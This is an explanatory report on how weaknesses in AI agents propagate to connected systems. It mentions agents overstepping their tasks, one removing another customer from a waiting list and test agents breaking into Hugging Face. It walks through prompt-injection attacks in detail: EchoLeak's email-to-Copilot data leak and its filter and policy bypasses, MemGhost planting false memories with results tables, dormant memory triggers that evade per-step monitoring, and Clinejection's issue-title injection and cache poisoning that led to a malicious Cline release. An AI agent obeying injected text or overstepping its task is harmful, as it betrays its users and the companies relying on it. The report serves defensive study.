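# AI security evaluations in which a local weakness spread to connected systems

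## How a weakness in one part of an AI agent reaches other systems

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. Companies use agents to answer mail, process invoices, search internal files and write software. Each of these jobs connects the model to existing systems, such as mailboxes, code repositories, payment systems and other firms' servers. Since 2025, security researchers, AI developers and government institutes have published evaluations in which a narrow flaw in one part of an agent, or a narrow skill of the model, had consequences several connections away. A propagation path is the chain of connections through which a weakness in one part causes an effect in another.

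### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching files, sending mail or running code. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also separates the harness from the environment, which it treats as the world of the task.

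Security also depends on the agent's memory, credentials and sandbox. Memory is text that the harness stores and later shows to the model again. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act with a given set of permissions. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach.

In each loop, the harness combines its own instructions, the user's request, stored memory and any tool results so far into one long text, which the model continues. If the continuation has the form of a tool call, the harness runs the tool with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the text and starts again. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, calls the harness the natural place to enforce rules because every action that starts with the model passes through it. The paper adds that a remote service, once called, can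 set off effects that the harness cannot detect. This limit matters for nearly all the cases.

In Anthropic's example of receipts from a business trip, a model without tools can read a receipt but cannot file it. A model that only writes text can misinform or offend, but a person still has to act on what it wrote. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They say agents differ from chatbots in three ways: agents act with delegated authority, carry memories and unfinished plans from step to step, and work among web pages, tickets and emails that strangers may have written.

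### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, an agent follows text in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user. In the indirect form, the attacker writes something that the AI system will later process, without ever interacting with the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the system approves the CV.

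In a similar attack called SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Applications can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot run the data as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, because they only process a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predict the next one. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter suspicious passages. These measures make attacks succeed less often, but they don't put a boundary inside the model. The argument doesn't rule out boundaries outside the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request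 into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A separate interpreter can then refuse an action regardless of what the model has read.

What an injected instruction can achieve depends on the permissions of the agent that follows it. A useful concept here is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that someone induces to use them on another's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler collected usage statistics, so its operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

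According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when the operators added the permission. The compiler held authority from both its user and its operators, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed passing the authority along with the file's name, so that users could hand over only files they were entitled to write.

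An agent is in the same position as the compiler in the classical confused deputy problem, because it acts with the user's authority while processing a stranger's text. The classical problem has a fix, but David C thinks the language-model version can only be made less likely and less harmful, so he calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies. He recommends estimating the potential harm by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

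### An invoice and a build server

An invented company has an assistant with three tools, which open incoming invoices, search company files and send mail. An invoice arrives containing a passage addressed to the assistant. Following David C's rule, suppose the model obeys the passage every time. In cases where the assistant lacks the invoice tool, an employee pastes the text in by hand.

| What the assistant has | Path that opens | What the invoice can affect |
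|---|---|---|
| Model alone | pasted invoice → model → answer | The answer, for instance a wrong account number, which does harm if the employee acts on it |
| Invoice tool only | invoice → model → answer | The same, without an employee choosing to submit it, and answers about other invoices in the same session |
| File search only | pasted invoice → model → company files → answer | Which files the assistant opens; confidential text may reach an employee who should not see it, but does not leave the company by itself |
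| Mail only | pasted invoice → model → mail → any recipient | Messages in the company's name, such as false payment requests; an outsider learns only what was already in the conversation |
| All three | invoice → model → company files → model → mail → attacker | Any file the search can reach, with no employee involved |
| All three, and a build server accepts the assistant's credential | the path above, then credential → build server → released software → customers | The company's software and the machines of those who install it |

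A build server turns source code into the programs that a company releases. The last row assumes that the file search can reach the credential, so that it is emailed out like any other file, and that the attacker can reach the build server from outside. If both assumptions hold, a malicious invoice becomes the start of a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they already trust.

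The model and the invoice are the same in every row. Neither file search nor mail leaks company files on its own, but the two together do. The Frontier Model Forum describes this combination, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. One proposed rule is never to give a single agent all three, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful. That rule isn't enough to protect the build server. An agent with no private data and no mail could still do damage there if it held the credential and could reach the machine, because the harm comes from writing to the server rather than leaking data. The person who made the last row possible may have been a build server administrator who had never heard of the invoice assistant, much as Hardy's compiler became unsafe without anyone editing the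 code that wrote the file.

The survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) draws graphs of this sort for agents in general and uses them to define the privilege-escalation distance, the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action. A larger distance means more barriers. If sending mail counts as privileged, the distance for the invoice assistant with mail is two, with one step from the invoice to the model and another from the model to mail. Adding file search or the build server leaves the distance at two, because it measures only how near the closest privileged action is. How much an attacker can reach after that is a separate quantity, which increases down the table.

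Governments worry about situations like the invented company's. The Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every action.

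### Five channels between the parts

The arrows in such a graph represent different kinds of connection, five of which recur in the published cases. The first is untrusted text, such as emails, web pages, bug reports and tool output, which is often the entry point. The second is credentials, which carry permissions from one system to another. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in particular about keys that organisations leave unchanged for long periods or share among several agents. The third is shared services, which connect machines that otherwise have no contact. For example, a package proxy is an internal server that fetches and stores software packages for machines without direct internet access.

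Stored memory and files can carry the effects of a weakness forward in time. An agent that saves a false statement can keep acting on it long after the email or page it came from is gone. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a distinct attack called memory poisoning. The remaining channel is other agents and people. If one agent fully trusts another, whoever controls the second can influence the first. An employee who approves an agent's requests without reading them can also let a weakness spread to other systems.

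Information about where something came from tends to get lost along any of these channels. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a paper on combining security controls for agents, calls this "security-context discontinuity", meaning that one control has an important fact that never reaches the next. In the invoice example, the invoice tool could record that the text came from a stranger, but the mail tool receives only a well-formed request from the company's own assistant.

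### Defects, capabilities and intentions

A defect is a part that doesn't work as it should, such as a tool that accepts a file path it should refuse or a firewall rule with a gap. A capability is the model's ability to find a route to other systems, which may run through defects or through functions that all work as designed. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang regard unsafe interactions between safe components as a central research problem. A company can patch a faulty tool, but a model able to find that fault may also be able to find others.

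The malicious invoice comes from an outside attacker, but an agent can also cause harm without one by overstepping while it pursues its assigned task. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not approved the step, and the agent could not undo it. This is called specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The best-known case, which is far larger, is the July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

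US officials make the same distinction. In January 2026, a government centre for AI standards issued NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. According to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, the request covers hostile data, compromised models, and agents that cause harm without any outside attack. A filter for malicious text won't stop the last kind of agent because there is no malicious text to find, but limits on credentials and network access apply whatever the cause.

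### What each kind of evidence can support

In a controlled experiment, researchers hold the model, harness and attack fixed over many attempts, changing one thing at a time. Among the published cases, only this design yields a reliable attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. The rate applies only to the configuration tested. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that the results of current agent evaluations can change with small changes in wording, and that these evaluations only partly reflect real deployments.

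Low attack success rates also need careful interpretation, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2 per cent success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87 per cent. Dehghantanha recommends reporting such worst cases by counting an attack as successful if any of several runs succeeds.

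In a demonstration, a researcher takes a real product, builds one working path through it and usually reports the path to the vendor. One success shows that the path existed on that date in that configuration, but not how often it would work. The researcher was also free to choose favourable conditions.

Simulated networks let testers watch long attacks that would be illegal or reckless on real networks. The testers build the machines and accounts, often with weaknesses included, so a successful attack is good evidence of what the model can do but weaker evidence that it would get past a particular company's defenders. A failed attack is harder to interpret, partly because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate observes.

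Another source of evidence is incidents during tests, in which an agent reached a real system that nobody meant it to reach. These incidents avoid the objection that the setting was artificial, but each is a single event that investigators have to reconstruct from logs, often without knowing how many other runs were uneventful. The first account frequently comes from the company whose agent was involved. Dehghantanha's survey grades evidence from A, for peer-reviewed work with published materials or formal proofs, down to D, for industry reports, and most incident reports would get a D. But the scale ranks publication and review, and an industry report can still be the best available source on whether the agent had a path to the other system.

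### Component tests and end-to-end tests

A component test examines one part (a model, tool, filter or sandbox) without the systems it will be connected to. For the invoice assistant, testers might give the model a thousand malicious invoices and count how often its output follows the instructions in them, or check that the mail tool rejects recipients outside an approved list.

An end-to-end test examines the assembled system, from the first input to the last effect on connected systems. Testers would set up a copy of the company's network with a decoy contract among the files, send an invoice to the accounts mailbox, and check whether the contract reaches an outside address or the build server produces altered software. They must first decide where the path begins and which result counts as harm. Nagaraja (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, finds that many early-stage risk assessments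 omit this step and list individual threats without showing how those threats form a path from an entry point to a concrete security goal. Dehghantanha's version of the test also specifies the preconditions, the boundary the attack must cross and the point at which testers stop it.

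## One email to an assistant: leaked files and planted memories

The invented invoice assistant closely resembles a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed on the live product that an outsider could make it leak company data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. In a controlled experiment from July 2026, a single email left a false note in an agent's memory, which changed the agent's answers in later sessions.

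### EchoLeak: from the mailbox to the company's files

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim Labs' own description of the attack. Before Copilot's model answers a question, the software around it searches the employee's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, internal websites and Teams chats. It adds what it finds to the model's context, the text the model works from. Only employees can query Copilot, and the attacker has no account or password. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, matched each step of the attack to the control that should have stopped it. They used public material and did not rerun the attack, so the technical details depend on Aim Labs' report.

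The first control was the company's mail filter, which looks for spam and malware. Aim Labs' email was plain text with no attachment, and Reddy and Gujral assume that it would reach the inbox. A filter that let it through would still pass a test for spam and malware, because the email could not harm a person who read it. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned it. Aim Labs made that more likely by covering many everyday office topics in one message. Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee never has to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

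Microsoft had placed a second filter, a classifier that looks for prompt injections, between the retrieved text and the model. It missed the email, whose instructions read like a routine request to the employee who received it. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. Testers usually measure a classifier by the share of known injections it catches, but a high share gives little assurance that it will catch an email like this one. A sentence that is harmless in a colleague's inbox can be dangerous in the context of a model that has just opened the company's files.

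At the next step, the model followed the email and copied the most sensitive information in its context into a web address in its answer. Anything in the context could leak, including earlier chat messages and any documents Copilot had retrieved. No control malfunctioned at this step. Copilot had read only what the employee was entitled to read, so a test of its file permissions would have found nothing wrong. But Microsoft had no effective rule about whose text could direct the use of those files. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation". Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch things for it, as in Hardy's confused deputy.

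So far the secret had only reached the screen of someone allowed to see it. To get it out of the company, the attacker needed the employee's browser to contact an outside server. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers to prevent this, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link, while the chat window also accepted an equivalent notation. The filter would have passed any test that used the usual notation, and the chat window displayed links correctly, but the mismatch between them let the attacker's link through. The employee still had to click it, so Aim Labs replaced the link with an image, which browsers fetch automatically.

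The last control was a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a web page may load images. The browser blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, which was not on the list. However, the list included Microsoft's own services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch an outside address on request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but that one required the employee to accept an invitation. Separate tests of the policy and the Teams service would both pass, because the browser does block unlisted addresses and the service does fetch what a user asks for. Finding the problem required checking what each approved service could itself contact.

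### Severity, repair and known harm

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula. One input is scope, which records whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond it. Microsoft set the scope to "changed", according to the public record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). A second assessment from July 2025, listed in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), set it to "unchanged" and recorded no effect on data integrity, where Microsoft had recorded a low one. Those inputs give a score of 7.5.

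The two assessments seem to differ about what counts as one component. If Copilot is a single product, the flaw let it disclose information it already had permission to read. If the mailbox, the model, the browser and the Teams service are separate parts, the effect crossed several boundaries. The second reading fits better because Aim Labs' attack needed all of those parts.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none either. These assurances come mainly from Microsoft itself, and outsiders have no obvious way to check them. Ravia also reports that before the repair, customers'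 administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral also estimated which defences would have stopped the leak. In their table, tighter limits on outgoing requests and human approval for outside content would both have stopped it, while labelling outside text as untrusted would not have been enough by itself. These are untested judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. In the table, the leak succeeds even if Copilot uses only internal sources by default, but elsewhere they write that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The case for limits on outgoing requests is stronger, because those limits would apply whatever the model had read.

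Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. In the blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. All of them combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Aim Labs added a route through several layers of protection in a widely used product, without requiring the user to click anything.

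### A false note in the agent's memory

EchoLeak's email could do harm only when Copilot's search returned it. That limit doesn't apply to an agent that keeps notes. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes one such personal agent, the open-source OpenClaw, which keeps its standing instructions and what it has learned about the user in plain text files. Its harness loads the most important files at the start of every session. If an email can get the agent to write a false statement in one of these, every later session starts with that statement.

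*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests this attack, which the researchers call stealth memory injection. They built a tool, MemGhost, to write the emails. They counted an attempt as a full success only if the agent saved the false note, its visible reply gave no sign of the attack, and the note changed the agent's behaviour in a separate session. In one test case, the note claimed that the user's daily limit on Zelle, a US payment service, had risen to $10,000.

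The researchers write the two sessions as two equations, here slightly simplified:

(y, Δs) = A(s, t, x)

(b, Δs′) = A(s ⊕ Δs, q, ∅)

A is the agent and s is its stored memory. In the first session, the agent performs a routine task t, such as checking the inbox, and reads the email x. It produces a visible reply y and a change to its memory Δs. In the second session, the user asks a new question q, and the agent works from the altered memory s ⊕ Δs to produce the behaviour b and perhaps a further change to its memory. No email is present in this session, which is written as ∅, so a filter that checks incoming mail has nothing to examine.

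The researchers started with 200 candidate false memories about health and safety, money, information, cybersecurity and everyday operations. They inserted each one directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, asked a related question, and kept the 108 that changed the answer. They used 52 of these to train a small language model to write the emails, with a simulated agent as the target, and set aside the other 56 for the test. For each test memory, the trained model wrote one email without feedback from the real target.

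The researchers tested six models on 56 cases in each of two modes, for a total of 672 attempts. In one mode, the agent checked mail in the background on a schedule, with no user watching. In the other, a user asked the agent to check the inbox and could read its reply. The two Claude models ran in an agent the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a software kit for building agents, and the other four ran in OpenClaw.

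| Model | Note saved | Later behaviour changed | Full success | Full success (user present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

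With a user present, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the note in 98.2 per cent of attempts and behaved differently later in 85.7 per cent. It seems much safer in this setting than without a user because its full-success rate is low, but that is because it tends to print its reasoning in the reply, where the user might notice the change. A user who skims the reply would still get the false answer later, so 85.7 per cent may be the better figure for estimating harm.

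The researchers also tried five simple handwritten attacks that told the agent to save the note and keep quiet. None of the five had a full success against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The trained attacker succeeded in 87.5 per cent of background attempts against GPT-5.4 and 71.4 per cent against Sonnet 4.6. The success rate therefore depended heavily on how much work the attacker had done beforehand, and a company that tested only with well-known injections would have wrongly concluded that both models were safe.

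The same emails worked on agents that the attacker had not trained against. With GPT-5.4 in the background, the full success rate was 80.4 per cent on NanoClaw and 82.1 per cent on Hermes. When the researchers replaced the text files with Mem0, a separate memory database, the rate was 85.7 per cent on both OpenClaw and Hermes. The models saved cybersecurity notes about as readily as other notes, but were less likely to act on them later.

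### Defences, vendors and limits

Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text for injections, missed about 92 per cent of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still saved the note in 49 per cent of attempts. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93 per cent of attacks on OpenClaw and 40 per cent on the Claude-based agent. These percentages come from sets that differ in size from the 56 test cases, so they aren't exactly comparable with the table.

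Having the user ask the agent to list what it had checked and done was simpler and had more effect on concealment. When the user asked, full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent, but the agent still saved the note in 67.9 per cent of attempts. Asking gives the user a chance to find the false note, which someone still has to delete.

The researchers wrote that they would report their findings to the developers of the affected agents and to the model providers before publication, but the results include no reply from any vendor. This record is weaker than EchoLeak's, where Microsoft acknowledged a specific flaw and fixed it.

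The most important limit on the numbers is how the researchers chose their cases. They had discarded 92 of the 200 candidate memories because those didn't alter OpenClaw's answers. The rates for later behaviour therefore apply only to memories known to work on at least one agent, and an attacker who planted an arbitrary lie would probably succeed less often. The results of another study from July 2026, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), are consistent with this. Its attack, GhostWriter, planted memories about 98 per cent of the time, but agents later acted on them only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so the selection of cases may explain only part of the difference.

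The MemGhost experiment also began with the email already in the inbox. Its agents used standard mail software, but the mailboxes were on a local test server with invented users, so the results don't account for spam filtering or checks on the sender. The researchers argue that such checks would not stop the attack, since an attacker can write from a legitimate domain or a compromised account. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers connected an inbox to an agent through Google sign-in. Their emails passed normal spam filters, and the agent saved the instructions in more than half of cases. The article doesn't name the paper, and the set-up differs from MemGhost's, so the figure can't be applied to MemGhost, but the experiment does suggest that delivery is not much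 of an obstacle.

Language models judged whether each attempt had succeeded, which adds some error. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the large differences, such as zero for the handwritten attacks against 87.5 per cent for the trained attacker. Small differences between models are less reliable, with only 56 cases each. The paper also reads like an early draft, and its limitations section opens with an unfinished sentence.

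### When the effect outlasts the session

Within one Copilot answer, EchoLeak spread from the mailbox to the company's files and sent data to the attacker. The email, the private data and the outgoing address were all in the same context. A tester could have seen the whole attack by sending the email, asking Copilot a question that matched it and watching the browser's outgoing requests.

The same procedure would miss a planted memory. In all 56 background attempts with GPT-5.4, the agent's visible output gave no sign of the attack, although the agent had saved the false note in 54 of them. A tester who looked only at that output would have recorded 56 passes. Comparing the memory files before and after the session would reveal the notes, but not which ones affect later behaviour. Five of the 54 had no effect. To find out, the tester has to open a new session and ask a question to which the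 note is relevant.

Memory is a separate propagation channel because a saved note loses its origin. The agent reads a stranger's claim, saves it using its own permission to edit files, and in the next session finds it among the facts it has stored about the user. Updating the injection filter later would not remove the note. The MemGhost paper recommends recording where each note came from, asking the user to confirm sensitive changes, and logging those changes. The GhostWriter paper proposes a policy on what an agent may save and a second check when it retrieves a memory, and reports a large drop in attack success with both in place.

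How long a planted note lasts is less clear. The MemGhost researchers didn't follow their agents over weeks of use, during which a memory system may merge, update or discard old notes. *MemPoison* (2026) partly addresses this. Its researchers planted memories and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of ordinary dialogue, and the attack success rate stayed high through all three kinds of maintenance. Merging reduced the agent's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81, so it damaged useful information without reliably removing the planted memories. Forty rounds is still a short time for an assistant that someone uses every day.

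A delay can also hide an attack from monitoring that examines one step at a time. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes examining 2,614 simulated attack runs with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others waited for a particular trigger. Both kinds could get past evaluations of individual steps until the effects appeared in later interactions.

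*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single crafted email plants a dormant memory in an AI agent. The memory activates only when the user later discusses a sensitive subject such as money, and the agent then sends private data to the attacker. A safeguard that checks for untrusted text and private data in the same session could miss this attack, because the untrusted text arrived in an earlier session.

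Tests of this path need several sessions and the memory system that the agent will actually use. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such tests, has agents create and process large amounts of memory before and after the attack. *MemoryDojo* found that one poisoned observation could influence later sessions, but memory systems differed substantially in how often they retrieved it, how far it spread and how much it changed the agent's behaviour. A company that switches memory systems after testing its model would have to run the test again.

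## A GitHub issue title that led to a malicious release of Cline

Just as a planted memory carries an attacker's text from one session of an agent to the next, a store in the systems that build software can carry files from a job that any outsider can influence to a job that publishes the finished product. In February 2026 this became a problem for Cline, an open-source AI coding tool that runs in code editors and on the command line. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use the title of a public bug report to take control of the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports. He argued that the attacker could get from there to Cline's releases. Eight days after he published, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline to real users.

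### Build pipelines and shared caches

A build pipeline is an automated series of jobs that turns source code into a published program. It fetches the outside packages the program needs, assembles and tests the program, and uploads the result to a registry where users can download it. Cline keeps its code on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, and runs its pipeline on GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions. An event, such as a new "issue" (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) or a set time of night, starts a workflow, which is a list of jobs that run on temporary machines. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a project like Cline.

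Downloading the same packages for every build is slow, so a job can save them in a build cache under a particular name. A later job that requests that name gets the saved copy and runs it. In GitHub Actions, any workflow can read and write the cache, even one that wasn't designed to use it, and workflows that run on a project's main branch share the same cache.

On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so that it could investigate the report and write a first response. The agent needed only to read the code and use a few GitHub commands, but Cline gave it a general command shell and tools for writing and editing files. Cline also chose a setting that let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

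### From the title to the publishing credentials

The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. Khan used the title to tell Claude to install a package he had prepared. Installing a package can run any code its author included, and Claude had no chance to inspect that code first.

Control of this job gave an attacker little by itself. Its GitHub credential could read the code and edit issues but not change the code, and the only other secret the job could access was a key to Anthropic's paid service. Someone reviewing only the workflow's permissions might have approved it.

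But the job shared a cache with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly job took its packages from the cache and held credentials for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension, and for npm, which distributes the command-line program. An attacker who replaced the cached packages could run code in the nightly job and copy its credentials.

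An attacker still needed a way to replace a cache entry, because no job can overwrite one and the issue-sorting job had no permission to delete one. In November 2025, GitHub began removing old entries as soon as a project's cache exceeded its size limit, instead of once a day. Khan recognised that an attacker could use this change to force out an existing entry and put another in its place. GitHub had made the change a month before Cline's bot existed, and neither company had an obvious reason to consider the two together.

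Cline's production releases had more protection than its nightly ones. The production release job did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. Neither measure helped, because the nightly credentials could also publish production versions. The two extension registries issue credentials to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions. On npm, the credential belonged to a package that both versions shared.

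Khan demonstrated only the first of these links. He ran the attack in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key, and reports that Claude carried out the instruction in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He inferred the other links from Cline's public workflow files, the registries' rules and GitHub's cache behaviour. He had reason to be confident, since he had written an open-source tool for poisoning caches and used it in earlier disclosures. Testing the other links on Cline itself would have meant attacking a live product.

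### Thirty-nine days without a proper reply

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and tried once more on 7 February. He received only what looked like an automated reply with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun to replace its credentials.

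By then someone else had tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes a deleted issue from 28 January that he recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. Its title contained instructions for Cline's agent, and the account that opened it had a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation. The wording closely followed tests that Khan had been running in a public copy of the repository since 2 January. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently, but denied that the account was his. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's public activity. If so, using a copy kept Khan's tests away from Cline's systems but revealed the method to the attacker while Cline had still not answered his report.

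Khan had meanwhile noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces his own cache-poisoning tool leaves when it malfunctions. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and found no unauthorised releases.

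Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, they checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page did not list the exposed token. Trying to use the exposed token would have revealed the mistake. Cline says it now tests the credential itself after a change.

### Version 2.3.0

On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, gives the same time. Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, the agent that the MemGhost researchers later attacked. It was the current version for about eight hours, until Cline released a clean one at 11:23 a.m. Cline marked 2.3.0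 as deprecated seven minutes later.

The commonly cited figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for software pipelines. Downloads can include automated builds and repeated installations, so the number of people affected is uncertain. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

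StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline with cryptographic proof of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary user account without such proof. Endor Labs, another security vendor, noticed the same difference. Cline lists publishing only with such proof among its changes after the attack, which suggests that a token alone had still been enough to publish.

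Rizwan and Likhith disagree about how much harm the release did. Rizwan writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk, whereas Likhith calls it a "particularly dangerous payload" because it runs in the background with access to the terminal and the disk. Rizwan understates the risk, since OpenClaw can run commands and nobody had agreed to install it. But one of Likhith's most serious points, a critical flaw in OpenClaw, concerns versions older than 2026.1.29, and the script requested the latest version in mid-February.

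The harm could have been much greater, because the same token could have published a program that stole passwords. Khan notes that Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and the nightly job also held the credentials for the editor extension. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extension. However, Cline did not correctly replace the extension's credentials until 9 February, so an attacker who obtained them at the end of January would have had more than a week to use them.

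### How firmly the release is tied to the flaw

| Link | Khan's evidence | Evidence from Cline's real project |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title → commands in the sorting job | Demonstrated in a copy | Issue with injected instructions on 28 January |
| Sorting job → shared cache | Inferred | Cline confirms that the jobs shared a cache |
| Cache → nightly release job | Inferred | Unusual failures from 31 January to 3 February |
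| Nightly job → publishing credentials | Inferred | Anonymous claim on 10 February |
| npm token → users | Inferred | Version 2.3.0 on 17 February |

Press and vendor accounts often treat the whole chain, from issue title to malicious release, as fact. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" to publish the release. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says more carefully that the flaw was "reportedly exploited". Cline's post-mortem supports the more careful wording. In it, Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" do with the title and the cache, then states as fact that a third party used the exposed token. He cites no log showing the token leaving the nightly job.

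Bargury claims high confidence that the account behind the January issue stole the credentials and published the release. But his working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), include a confidence table, drafted by his AI tool, that rates the claim that this account published version 2.3.0 as "low" for lack of direct evidence. His report also dates the theft to 03:51 UTC on 28 January, the minute the issue opened. By the route Khan described, the attacker would have had to wait for the next nightly run, at about 02:00 UTC the following day.

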